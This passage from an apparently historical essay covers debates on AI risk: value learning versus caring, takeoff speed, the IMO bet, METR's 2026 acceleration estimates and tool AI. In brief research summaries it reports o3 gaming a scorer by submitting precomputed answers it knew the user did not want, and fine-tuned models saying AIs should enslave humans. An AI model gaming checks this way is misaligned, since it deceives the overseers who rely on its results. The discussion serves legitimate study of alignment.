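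Hibbard's new design had two stages. In the first, the machine only observes, and builds a model of the world that includes each person's preferences. In the second, it acts by choosing futures that the modelled people rate highly. Because the ratings come from models of people as they are now, the machine has less to gain by altering those people. The Singularity Institute gave the paper a $1,000 prize for the best work on safety at the AGI-12 conference in Oxford, and announced it in its *December 2012 Newsletter*. MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013) adds that Hibbard became a research associate during the conference, and that his dialogue with Muehlhauser had partly inspired his papers, which built on one of MIRI's own.

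MIRI therefore did recognise its old critic, but only once he was working on its version of the problem. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) described the prize paper as largely forgotten. But he saw some vindication in a new book by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, who also proposed machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour.

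### Knowing and caring

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher whom Yudkowsky had removed from SL4 in 2006, turned Hibbard's complaint into an argument about how minds work. He published it in a 2012 essay and developed it in a 2014 conference paper. Loosemore considered a machine that is about to do something horrible because its goal code requires it. The machine knows that people will be appalled and that fallible programmers wrote the code as a rough statement of something else. Loosemore argued that if the machine went ahead, it would be treating one line of reasoning as infallible despite overwhelming evidence that the reasoning had gone wrong. He concluded that a machine that reasoned like this would make too many other mistakes to ever become superintelligent.

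He also had in mind an alternative design that replaced the single goal statement with thousands of weak constraints. These would shape each decision together, so no one faulty constraint could override the rest of the machine's knowledge.

Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, replied to the earlier essay in September 2013 with *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He summarised his case in the comments under *Magical Categories*, arguing that a superintelligence could easily work out what people want, but that this would not make it want the same thing. He added that its makers could not leave the problem for the machine to solve later, because an early AI that people could still control would not be clever enough to work out human values, and by the time it was, they could no longer control it.

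Loosemore's reasoning is sound for beliefs. A robot that ignores evidence about where a wall is will keep hitting it, and is clearly not superintelligent. But a machine can ignore evidence about what its makers intended without becoming any worse at predicting or planning. Biologists, for example, know that sex evolved because it produces offspring, and they still use contraception. So the failure that Loosemore expected to affect everything the machine does may affect only its choice of goals.

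His design is harder to dismiss. If a machine's goals depend on concepts it keeps learning, its goals can improve as its understanding does. Bensinger answered that somebody has to build that connection, and that building it is the whole problem. This is fair, but it is no reason to think the connection is especially hard to build.

Bensinger's second step is weaker because it depends on the order of events. He assumed that an AI would be good at programming and start improving itself before it understood human values well. A commenter asked why values should be different from language, since nobody expects to type a dictionary into a machine. Bensinger replied that small mistakes in English are harmless, while a small permanent mistake about values could ruin the future. His reply is a reason to demand more accuracy from a machine that learns values, but it does not show that learning will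 fail.

Loosemore's objection was answered, and the smile example meanwhile remained in use. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, from 2014, describes training a machine to bring about whatever is associated with camera images of smiling people. It warns that a powerful search will find solutions that would never occur to a person, and this warning does not assume that the machine is stupid.

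### Goertzel, Wang and Kruel's experts

Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems and had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, criticised the institute on his blog in October 2010. He used the name "Scary Idea" for its claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without proof that it was friendly would very probably end the human race. He could not find a careful written argument for this claim, so he tried to write one himself. One step was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would not care about people, and Goertzel objected that engineers do not pick minds at random. He wanted researchers to build early systems and learn about safety by experimenting with them.

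In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, the two men agreed that a good outcome would take careful effort, but Muehlhauser suspected that they disagreed about how to reason. Over the next few years the Institute published fuller arguments, as Goertzel had requested, but his point about random minds went unanswered. In 2012 Muehlhauser was still telling Hibbard that billions of possible goal systems lead to extinction, and Bensinger later wrote that unfriendly machines seem easier to build because they are the more general class. Both argued from the number of possible minds without showing that engineers are likely to build a typical one.

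Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, had his own dialogue with Muehlhauser in 2012. He expected an intelligent machine's goals to depend on its experience as well as its design, so educating it well would be an important part of making it safe. He also doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety without a realistic design to apply it to. One LessWrong reader thought Wang was politely calling the Institute's staff crackpots.

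Yudkowsky had already replied to Wang's idea about education, in a passage that Bensinger liked to quote. He argued that children respond to kind parents because evolution has equipped them to, and that a machine that only wants paperclips would lack this capacity, however lovingly people raised it. This reply assumes that the machine's goals are fixed from the start, but Wang was describing a machine whose goals could change.

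Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user in Germany, tried to get people outside the community to review the ideas. In August 2010 he asked on the site whether he should believe the Institute's claims, and said he was looking for some form of peer review. Another user told him he lacked the education to evaluate Yudkowsky's work, and Kruel did not claim otherwise. From 2011 he emailed a set of questions to AI researchers and posted their answers. He asked when they expected machines to match people, how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction, and how quickly a machine might go from human level to far beyond it. Legg put the risk of extinction at perhaps 5% or perhaps 50%, and said nobody had a good estimate. Many of the other researchers were much less worried.

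Kruel's requests for opinions were the closest the forum came to sending a paper to referees, but he did not ask for a report on a particular argument. A busy professor could answer in one line without having read anything by Yudkowsky. Sceptical answers of that kind mostly went unchallenged, because a number without reasons gives people little to reply to.

### Language models and the old claim

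Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, reopened the question in October 2023 with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that MIRI had treated writing down a usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as a large part of the problem. He did not say that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. GPT-4, OpenAI's best language model at the time, could read a description of a situation and judge it about as sensibly as an ordinary person, so programmers now more or less had such a function and could call it from other software. Barnett concluded that the whole problem was easier than MIRI had thought, although somebody still had to make a machine act on those judgements.

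Yudkowsky replied that getting a concept into a machine's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Another defender complained of having told people about every two weeks for a decade that the AI would know what they cared about but would not care about it itself.

The old texts support both sides. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the "real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning that people had to convey the boundaries of categories like "good". Muehlhauser told Hibbard in 2012 that he could not explain what he meant by such things in conversation, let alone in code, and that researchers might need to solve huge parts of philosophy first. This is very close to what Barnett said MIRI had believed. But in the same dialogue Muehlhauser also wrote that most of the difficulty lay in building an AI capable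 of taking such a goal at all. The replies to Barnett answered his argument about preferences but not his historical claim, because "we always meant preferences" does not account for the passages about communication.

Readers had much the same argument in the comments on *Magical Categories* some sixteen years after it appeared. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, reported that a language model correctly rejected the microscopic smileys. He thought this undermined the calculation about possible concepts, since training had evidently picked out a sensible one. Another user replied that a model trained to please human raters would give the right answer regardless of what it was inclined to do. Turner's test is therefore good evidence of what models understand, but weak evidence of what they would do with more power.

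A good judge of outcomes may also become unreliable when a powerful system searches for whatever the judge rates most highly. Suppose the judge wrongly gives top marks to one plan in a million. Someone who asks it about a few dozen plans will probably never see a mistake. A system that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand bad ones with top marks, and if excellent plans are rarer than that, it will usually choose a bad one. Barnett's argument is therefore weaker when a superintelligence optimizes for the judge's ratings than when people use the judge on ordinary proposals.

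In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published more direct evidence on whether a machine that knows what people want will do it. METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on programming tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found and submitted the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. When the testers asked, o3 could answer that this was not what the user wanted. Hibbard and Loosemore had found it hard to believe that a capable machine would understand its instructions and still do something else, but o3 did so on a small scale.

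An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), partly supports each side. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including that AIs should enslave humans. Such narrow training probably would not have had such broad effects unless the model already had some general concept of bad behaviour, which the calculation of 2008 would not have led anyone to expect. But a little extra training changed how the model used that concept.

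## Staged debate over how fast AI would take off

When Yudkowsky ended his exchange with Hibbard by saying that he had to move on, nobody could make him continue. A staged debate puts more pressure on both sides to keep answering, because two named people agree on a question and take turns to post, and readers notice if one stops. Anyone can comment, but no editor or judge rules on the result. Hanson and Yudkowsky held the best-known debate of this kind on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, over whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

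### Two bloggers and one question

The debate began on 12 November and lasted about a month. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints 27 posts by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky and three by guests, Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. It includes the debaters' comments on each other's posts, but readers have to go back to the blog for everyone else's.

Hanson now had a single opponent, unlike in his failed attempt at a review in 1998, and within a week he had listed what they agreed on. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and thought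 Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Hanson's case from economic growth

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. It uses each improvement to produce the next, keeps the best ones secret, and plans to emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

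Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this rare head start, the team never became unusually productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

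He thought the same was true of minds. Later in the debate he praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years typing common-sense facts into a computer, because he believed that an intelligent system depends more on how much it knows than on clever design. Projects can buy, copy or trade knowledge, so one that falls behind can catch up, and one that keeps its knowledge to itself has to outdo all the others combined.

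Hanson also made a forecast based on the history of growth. He counted four occasions when a faster kind of growth had appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and industry by nearly 70. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own estimate was shorter, a week to a month. He thought the change would take a few years at most, and that it would be substantially overdue if it had not happened within a century.

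Hanson was predicting a fast takeoff, with an economy that doubles every month and so grows about 4,000-fold in a year. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would share in that growth. He thought farming and industry had spread to many peoples and firms mainly because information leaked between competitors, and he expected leaks to continue. He also guessed that the new growth would come from emulations, copies of human brains running on computers, and that these were two to six decades away.

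### Yudkowsky's case for a single project

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's figures left out what had caused the growth. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had held for decades while engineers' brains ran at the same speed. If the engineers thought a million times faster, Yudkowsky expected chips to improve faster than the past trend. He declined to say how much faster, and admitted he had never thought that his theory should produce numbers until Hanson brought it up at a conference in Oxford.

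For problems with many close precedents, Yudkowsky recommended looking at how similar cases had turned out. For something really new, he preferred what he called the "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes and accepting only rough conclusions that have much stronger support than the alternatives. Hanson replied that a method nobody else has tested needs a better argument than a method economists have used many times.

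Yudkowsky chose different precedents. For billions of years, he wrote, nothing in the universe built on earlier successes. A star that burned for a long time, for example, did not make the next star burn longer. Then a molecule began to copy itself with occasional errors, and the better copies spread. He argued that the search for better designs mattered, not the amount of material, so a few dozen modern cells would have been more useful to the early Earth than tons of primitive replicators. Human brains in turn improved on evolution's search, and he expected AI to improve on the brain's.

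His argument then turned to feedback. Evolution produced human brains and brains produced science, but scientists have not used what they learned to redesign their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own program would close this loop. A simple equation illustrates what might happen. Let *I* be the system's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that it improves at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*a*, with time in years. The exponent *a* measures how much greater ability speeds up further improvement.

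| Exponent | Time to become 10 times as able | Time to become 100 times as able |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = ½ | 4.3 years | 18 years |
| *a* = 1 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| *a* = 2 | 0.9 years | 0.99 years |

With *a* = 2, ability becomes infinite after exactly one year, so the equation must break down before then. Yudkowsky argued that a closed loop would probably either fizzle out or explode, because steady, moderate growth requires returns in a narrow range. Hanson answered that many things speed each other up in a real economy, but the total usually still grows at a steady rate. A model that includes only two of them and ignores diminishing returns can produce an infinite result. Neither man had a measurement of *a*. Two years later, Chalmers lacked a similar measurement for his proportionality thesis.

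### What each conceded

Hanson acted on some criticisms almost at once. He had posted a list of factors that decide how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead, and had described a dominant winner as "unfriendly". Yudkowsky complained that he himself used the word to describe an AI's values, and that a very powerful AI could still be kind. Hanson apologised and rewrote the sentence. Yudkowsky then suggested more factors, and Hanson added many of them to the list.

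One of Yudkowsky's additions was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would have more of this sort of advantage than teams of people with tools, as Yudkowsky's whole case required.

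Yudkowsky also asked how surprised Hanson would be if his series of growth rates failed to continue. Hanson put the probability of that between a quarter and a half. This was a large concession, because his forecast rested on the series. But it did little to support Yudkowsky's view, since growth could depart from the pattern without one project taking over.

Hanson kept asking for the best statement of the takeoff argument so that he could criticise it. Near the end, in a post called *What Core Argument?*, he complained that there was not much of an argument. He guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario required about 60 doublings of ability in roughly a week, a growth factor of a billion billion. Yudkowsky answered with *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions without the reasons for them. A journal referee would have asked for the central argument at the start and refused to go on without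 it, whereas Hanson could only ask again.

Two debaters also have little reason to examine what they agree on. Hanson's list of shared views mentioned two routes to machine intelligence, writing the program by hand and copying a brain. Companies have since got furthest by training large neural networks on data. Yudkowsky had mocked this approach during the debate, arguing that not knowing how a network works cannot make it work better. Both men also assumed that the machine would pursue goals of its own, an assumption the funder Holden Karnofsky questioned in 2012 when he proposed "tool AI".

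### A vote and a technical report

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson reported the result on his blog and said people could probably learn little about him from it, because contrarians usually win such votes. Twenty people who voted the first time did not vote the second time, so the count may not show that anyone changed their mind.

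The more useful result came in 2013, when Yudkowsky wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which fills about 150 pages at the end of the collected volume. It treats takeoff as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much more thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Hanson had suggested using the tools of growth economics before the debate began, so Yudkowsky had largely taken up this criticism, five years late. The report did not establish what the returns were, and it did not refute Hanson's objection that they would diminish.

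### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, took over as Yudkowsky's main opponent. In a 2018 essay, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year. Christiano reasoned that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that companies will already be competing to make money from it, leaving little room for one project to jump ahead. Yudkowsky thought AI might change the economy very little until somebody found a missing piece.

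Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in online chats in 2021, which MIRI published, and tried to find an event on which they would bet differently. Yudkowsky named several things he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including a company spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano did not expect that before the dangerous period either. He offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and then he would have little use for the money.

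They settled for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano (2022) set out the terms early that year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard, under the usual time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later took as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky did not require anyone to publish the AI's code in advance, as long as the ability existed by the end of 2025.

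Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he counted problem 3 instead.

Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each side would deserve. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. Failure would earn Christiano log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold. A reader objected that this was far too large a change for a question that neither man had studied for long. Christiano basically agreed and moved the passage to a footnote.

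Other readers knew more about the subject than the debaters. A former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest pointed out that existing software could probably solve most of the geometry problems, so a program could win gold without being able to solve the hardest problem. Another reader said that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Christiano, who called his forecast a test of intuition about a field he had never worked in, thought the point about geometry was plausible but did not change his numbers.

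### The result in 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one point short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. They solved problem 6, which only five contestants did. But because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 counted instead under Christiano's rule, and the systems did not solve it.

A year later an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his weblog. Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later. A commenter under the bet at first doubted that this met the terms, but the prediction market eventually resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won his bit. The 4% event did not happen by the end of the period, because the OpenAI model did not solve problem 6, as its makers acknowledged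 in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would be evidence that engineering effort could produce sudden gains that steadily scaling models would not. OpenAI's account fits this fairly well, since three people got the result after a two-month sprint. But he had also warned that few people had invested in proving theorems by machine and that there was almost no earlier trend to break, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about more crowded fields. After the result, one reader wrote that they had lost track of what the disagreement had been about.

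### The evidence of 2026

Better evidence came from inside Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Staff from METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster the company's models were improving and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

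METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

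This is the loop Yudkowsky described, in which AI helps to build better AI. But two years' progress in one year is far slower than the scenario Hanson attacked, which had 60 doublings in a week. The returns also seem to diminish steeply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

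Doubling the rate of progress took something like a tenfold increase in researchers' effective speed. Hanson was right to expect a strong brake on progress, but an explosion is still possible because better models could raise researchers' speed faster than the remaining ideas get harder. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

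Two forum posts question how much of the change comes from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers will also buy them more computing power for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the rise on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. AI would still have prompted some of that extra spending, so the estimates with and without this adjustment partly measure different things.

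The other criticism weakens the self-improvement story more. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous user nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that in 2024 OpenAI's models had also begun improving about twice as fast. AI agents were then too weak to have helped much, and the likely cause was a new way of training models to reason. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. If so, the episode looks like one of Hanson's leaks, in which a competitor falls behind and then catches up.

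Readers cannot check METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers. In 2008, anyone with an internet connection could examine everything that Hanson and Yudkowsky relied on. Companies now own the decisive data on takeoff, and critics on a forum can use only what the companies release.

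Hanson has so far been more right about how AI would develop. Several companies have stayed close together, each with a large staff and enormous spending on computers, and none went from nearly powerless to dominant without warning. His guess that emulations would come first looks wrong. He was half right about content, since language models do need a vast stock of human knowledge, but they absorb it from text through a fairly simple general method, without anyone typing in the facts. Yudkowsky cited this kind of generality as support for his side in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. He wrote that he had lost money betting against its predecessor because events had turned out more extreme than his own position. Hanson replied that a big advance at one game was weak evidence about progress across all tasks.

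The economic jump that Hanson forecast has not begun. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) argues that the tasks people still have to do will hold back the rest of the economy. If AI eventually takes over almost all of these tasks, he thinks growth might exceed 5% a year. At 5%, output doubles in about 14 years, far longer than the week to a month that Hanson forecast. Jones finished the article before he joined Anthropic on leave from Stanford.

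Christiano has moved a long way towards expecting rapid change. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrives that soon and quickly transforms the economy, the takeoff will be fast by Christiano's own definition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

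Measurements have changed more minds than the debates did. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes forecasters moving their dates earlier within two weeks of the report, some of them too far in his opinion. People still disagree, but about narrower questions. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil that November, expecting a debate, and found that they agreed on more than he had thought. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

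## Reviews by a sceptical funder in 2012 and 2016

A charity that ignores a funder's questions may lose money, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky risked only looking evasive if they ignored a question. GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, kept getting requests to evaluate the Singularity Institute. In May 2012 its co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend it. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, and it commissioned outside experts to review the Institute's research before deciding on a grant.

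### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued first that even a machine designed to be friendly would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument by the Institute that its machine was safe. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched on an all-powerful machine without testing it, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. He quoted a LessWrong comment in which Wei Dai pointed out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still publish faulty security proofs or correctly prove the wrong thing. Karnofsky thought Dai understated the risk, since the machine's model of the world might also be wrong in a way that showed up only after the machine had started changing things.

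His second objection was that the Institute ignored a safer kind of machine, which he called "tool AI". His third was that the Institute's predictions depended on a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine better than people at everything. If powerful specialised programs came first, people could use them to rethink the whole problem, and a theory from 2012 would be useless. He also thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

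Karnofsky also doubted the organisation. Few experts had endorsed it, and it avoided objective tests of its abilities. Its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational but had no great achievements to support this, and they spent much of their time on blogging and rationality training. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than donating.

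Several people read a draft, including Muehlhauser, Alexander Kruel and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky warned that he might not read all the comments, since anyone could write one in a few minutes. But he promised to consider up to 50,000 words that the Institute officially endorsed. He said that poor material could lower his opinion of the Institute, which gave it a reason to choose its best arguments.

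### Tool AI as a program

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is the published record of their discussion, which began by phone and continued by email.

Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. The program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver. Karnofsky imagined a much more powerful program of the same kind, and first wrote it in two lines of code: one predicts the result of a hypothetical action from existing data, and the other prints the prediction. He later wrote a fuller version, which amounts to this:

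1. Work out what the user wants.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome by how well it fits what the user wants.
4. Show the user the best action and its expected results.

An agent would follow the first three steps and then carry out the action. Karnofsky thought that the calculation and the action were separate parts of nearly all software. If so, programmers could turn an agent into a tool by changing the last step, and then use the tool to study how to build a safe agent.

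Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because somebody would only have to write a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best action and carried it out. In his example, the program queries the tool for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to gain power, and doubted that research on friendliness would help with that. He had also written that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

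A 2008 discussion on LessWrong's predecessor had come close to this idea. Yudkowsky wrote about machines that only answer questions, and argued that even they would need goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky noticed that two commenters, Shane Legg and Denis Bider, seemed to be picturing something like a tool, but that the discussion ended there, leaving the objection unresolved for almost four years.

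### The Institute's replies

Yudkowsky's reply in June 2012 addressed only tool AI. He argued that the program looked safe because Karnofsky had described it in English, and that each step in the description hid a hard problem. For example, no machine can examine every possible action, so it has to search selectively, and its suggestions will depend on how it searches as well as how it scores the options. To plan better than people do, it might need to do original research and write new programs, which Google Maps does not do.

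He also worried about the last step, showing the user the result. A chess program's full reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, and nobody can check by eye that a proposed protein will fold as the machine predicts. If programmers reward the machine for explanations that people accept, it has to predict how the reader will react and choose its words accordingly. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine, which only answers questions, reports that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

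The example is a valid objection to a machine that chooses answers for their effects. Karnofsky had specified that his tool would not do this and would only summarise its calculation. But it is unclear whether a summary of billions of steps could be useful without some method of choosing what to include, and the tool's safety depends on that method.

Yudkowsky also denied that the Institute had been negligent. He argued that neither I.J. Good nor Marvin Minsky had seen tool AI as the obvious solution, that the leading AI textbook did not present it as one, and that plenty of software acts without asking, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares. He concluded that people would need specialists in finding hidden dangers whichever kind of machine they built, and that the Institute existed to employ them.

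Karnofsky continued the argument in the comments. He asked whether someone could remove the actions from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, and keep its predictions. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only what its sensors will register. It might represent the world internally as atoms, as quarks or in some form nobody would recognise, so its users could not ask it what would happen to people. Karnofsky thought programmers often made readable displays for software that worked very differently from human thinking. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms and was far harder to interpret than Google Maps. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good displays for understanding it. He accepted that advanced AI might need a different approach from normal software,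 but still wanted to know exactly why.

Muehlhauser replied to the rest of the post in July. He argued that the first objection depended on the second, because if tools were not much safer than agents, Karnofsky was only repeating the Institute's own view that friendliness was hard. He answered the third by writing that the case for research did not need a sudden jump. He said that machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people liked, and that a team of specialists could change its plans as the technology developed. The Institute kept its position on all three objections.

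### What the Institute changed

Before publication, Muehlhauser had agreed that some of Karnofsky's complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and said the others were incorrect but had not yet been addressed in clear writing. He put tool AI in the second group. The Institute therefore accepted that its published case had gaps, and the two long replies began to fill them.

The Institute was also becoming better organised. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011, when he joined the staff. Before then it had no working donor database and no strategic plan, and it ignored its accountant's recommendations. By May 2012 it had a plan and published monthly progress reports, and three or four people were checking its bank accounts.

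Karnofsky's post cannot have caused changes that came before it, although he had already raised some of the same complaints with the Institute in a 2011 interview. Yudkowsky commented that the improvements would have been impossible without the higher funding of recent years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, replying that many of them had cost very little and came straight from a *Dummies* guide to running a nonprofit. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody from the Institute had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the money had kept it going until it found someone who could.

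### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from a sceptic to an advocate of funding work on AI risk. He explained the change more fully in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts. Since they were not endorsing the Institute, he inferred that they had strong arguments against it that they had not bothered to publish. Tool AI was his best guess at what those arguments were. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know more people who worked on AI. He began to think that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious.

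Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave AI researchers a good reason to publish a refutation if they had one. Karnofsky had expected them to ignore the book or attack it, but Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem with machines' values. The criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak to him, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that no hidden refutation existed. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

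Karnofsky had also learned more about machine learning. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, might produce a good agent more easily than a good tool. Large neural networks are hard to interpret, so it is difficult to display their reasoning clearly. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that he could hardly imagine trial and error producing general intelligence, because the method seemed to need a perfect simulation of the world.

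He does not list either of the 2012 replies among his reasons, though he does credit MIRI with fixing some of its organisational problems, especially its lack of focus. He changed his mind mostly because of evidence about what AI researchers believed and were building. Part of his reasoning is weak. He first took the experts' silence as a sign that they had a good argument against MIRI, and later took their silence about tool AI as a sign that his own argument was poor, but silence is weak evidence for either conclusion if most researchers had not thought about the subject.

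### Tools and agents since 2012

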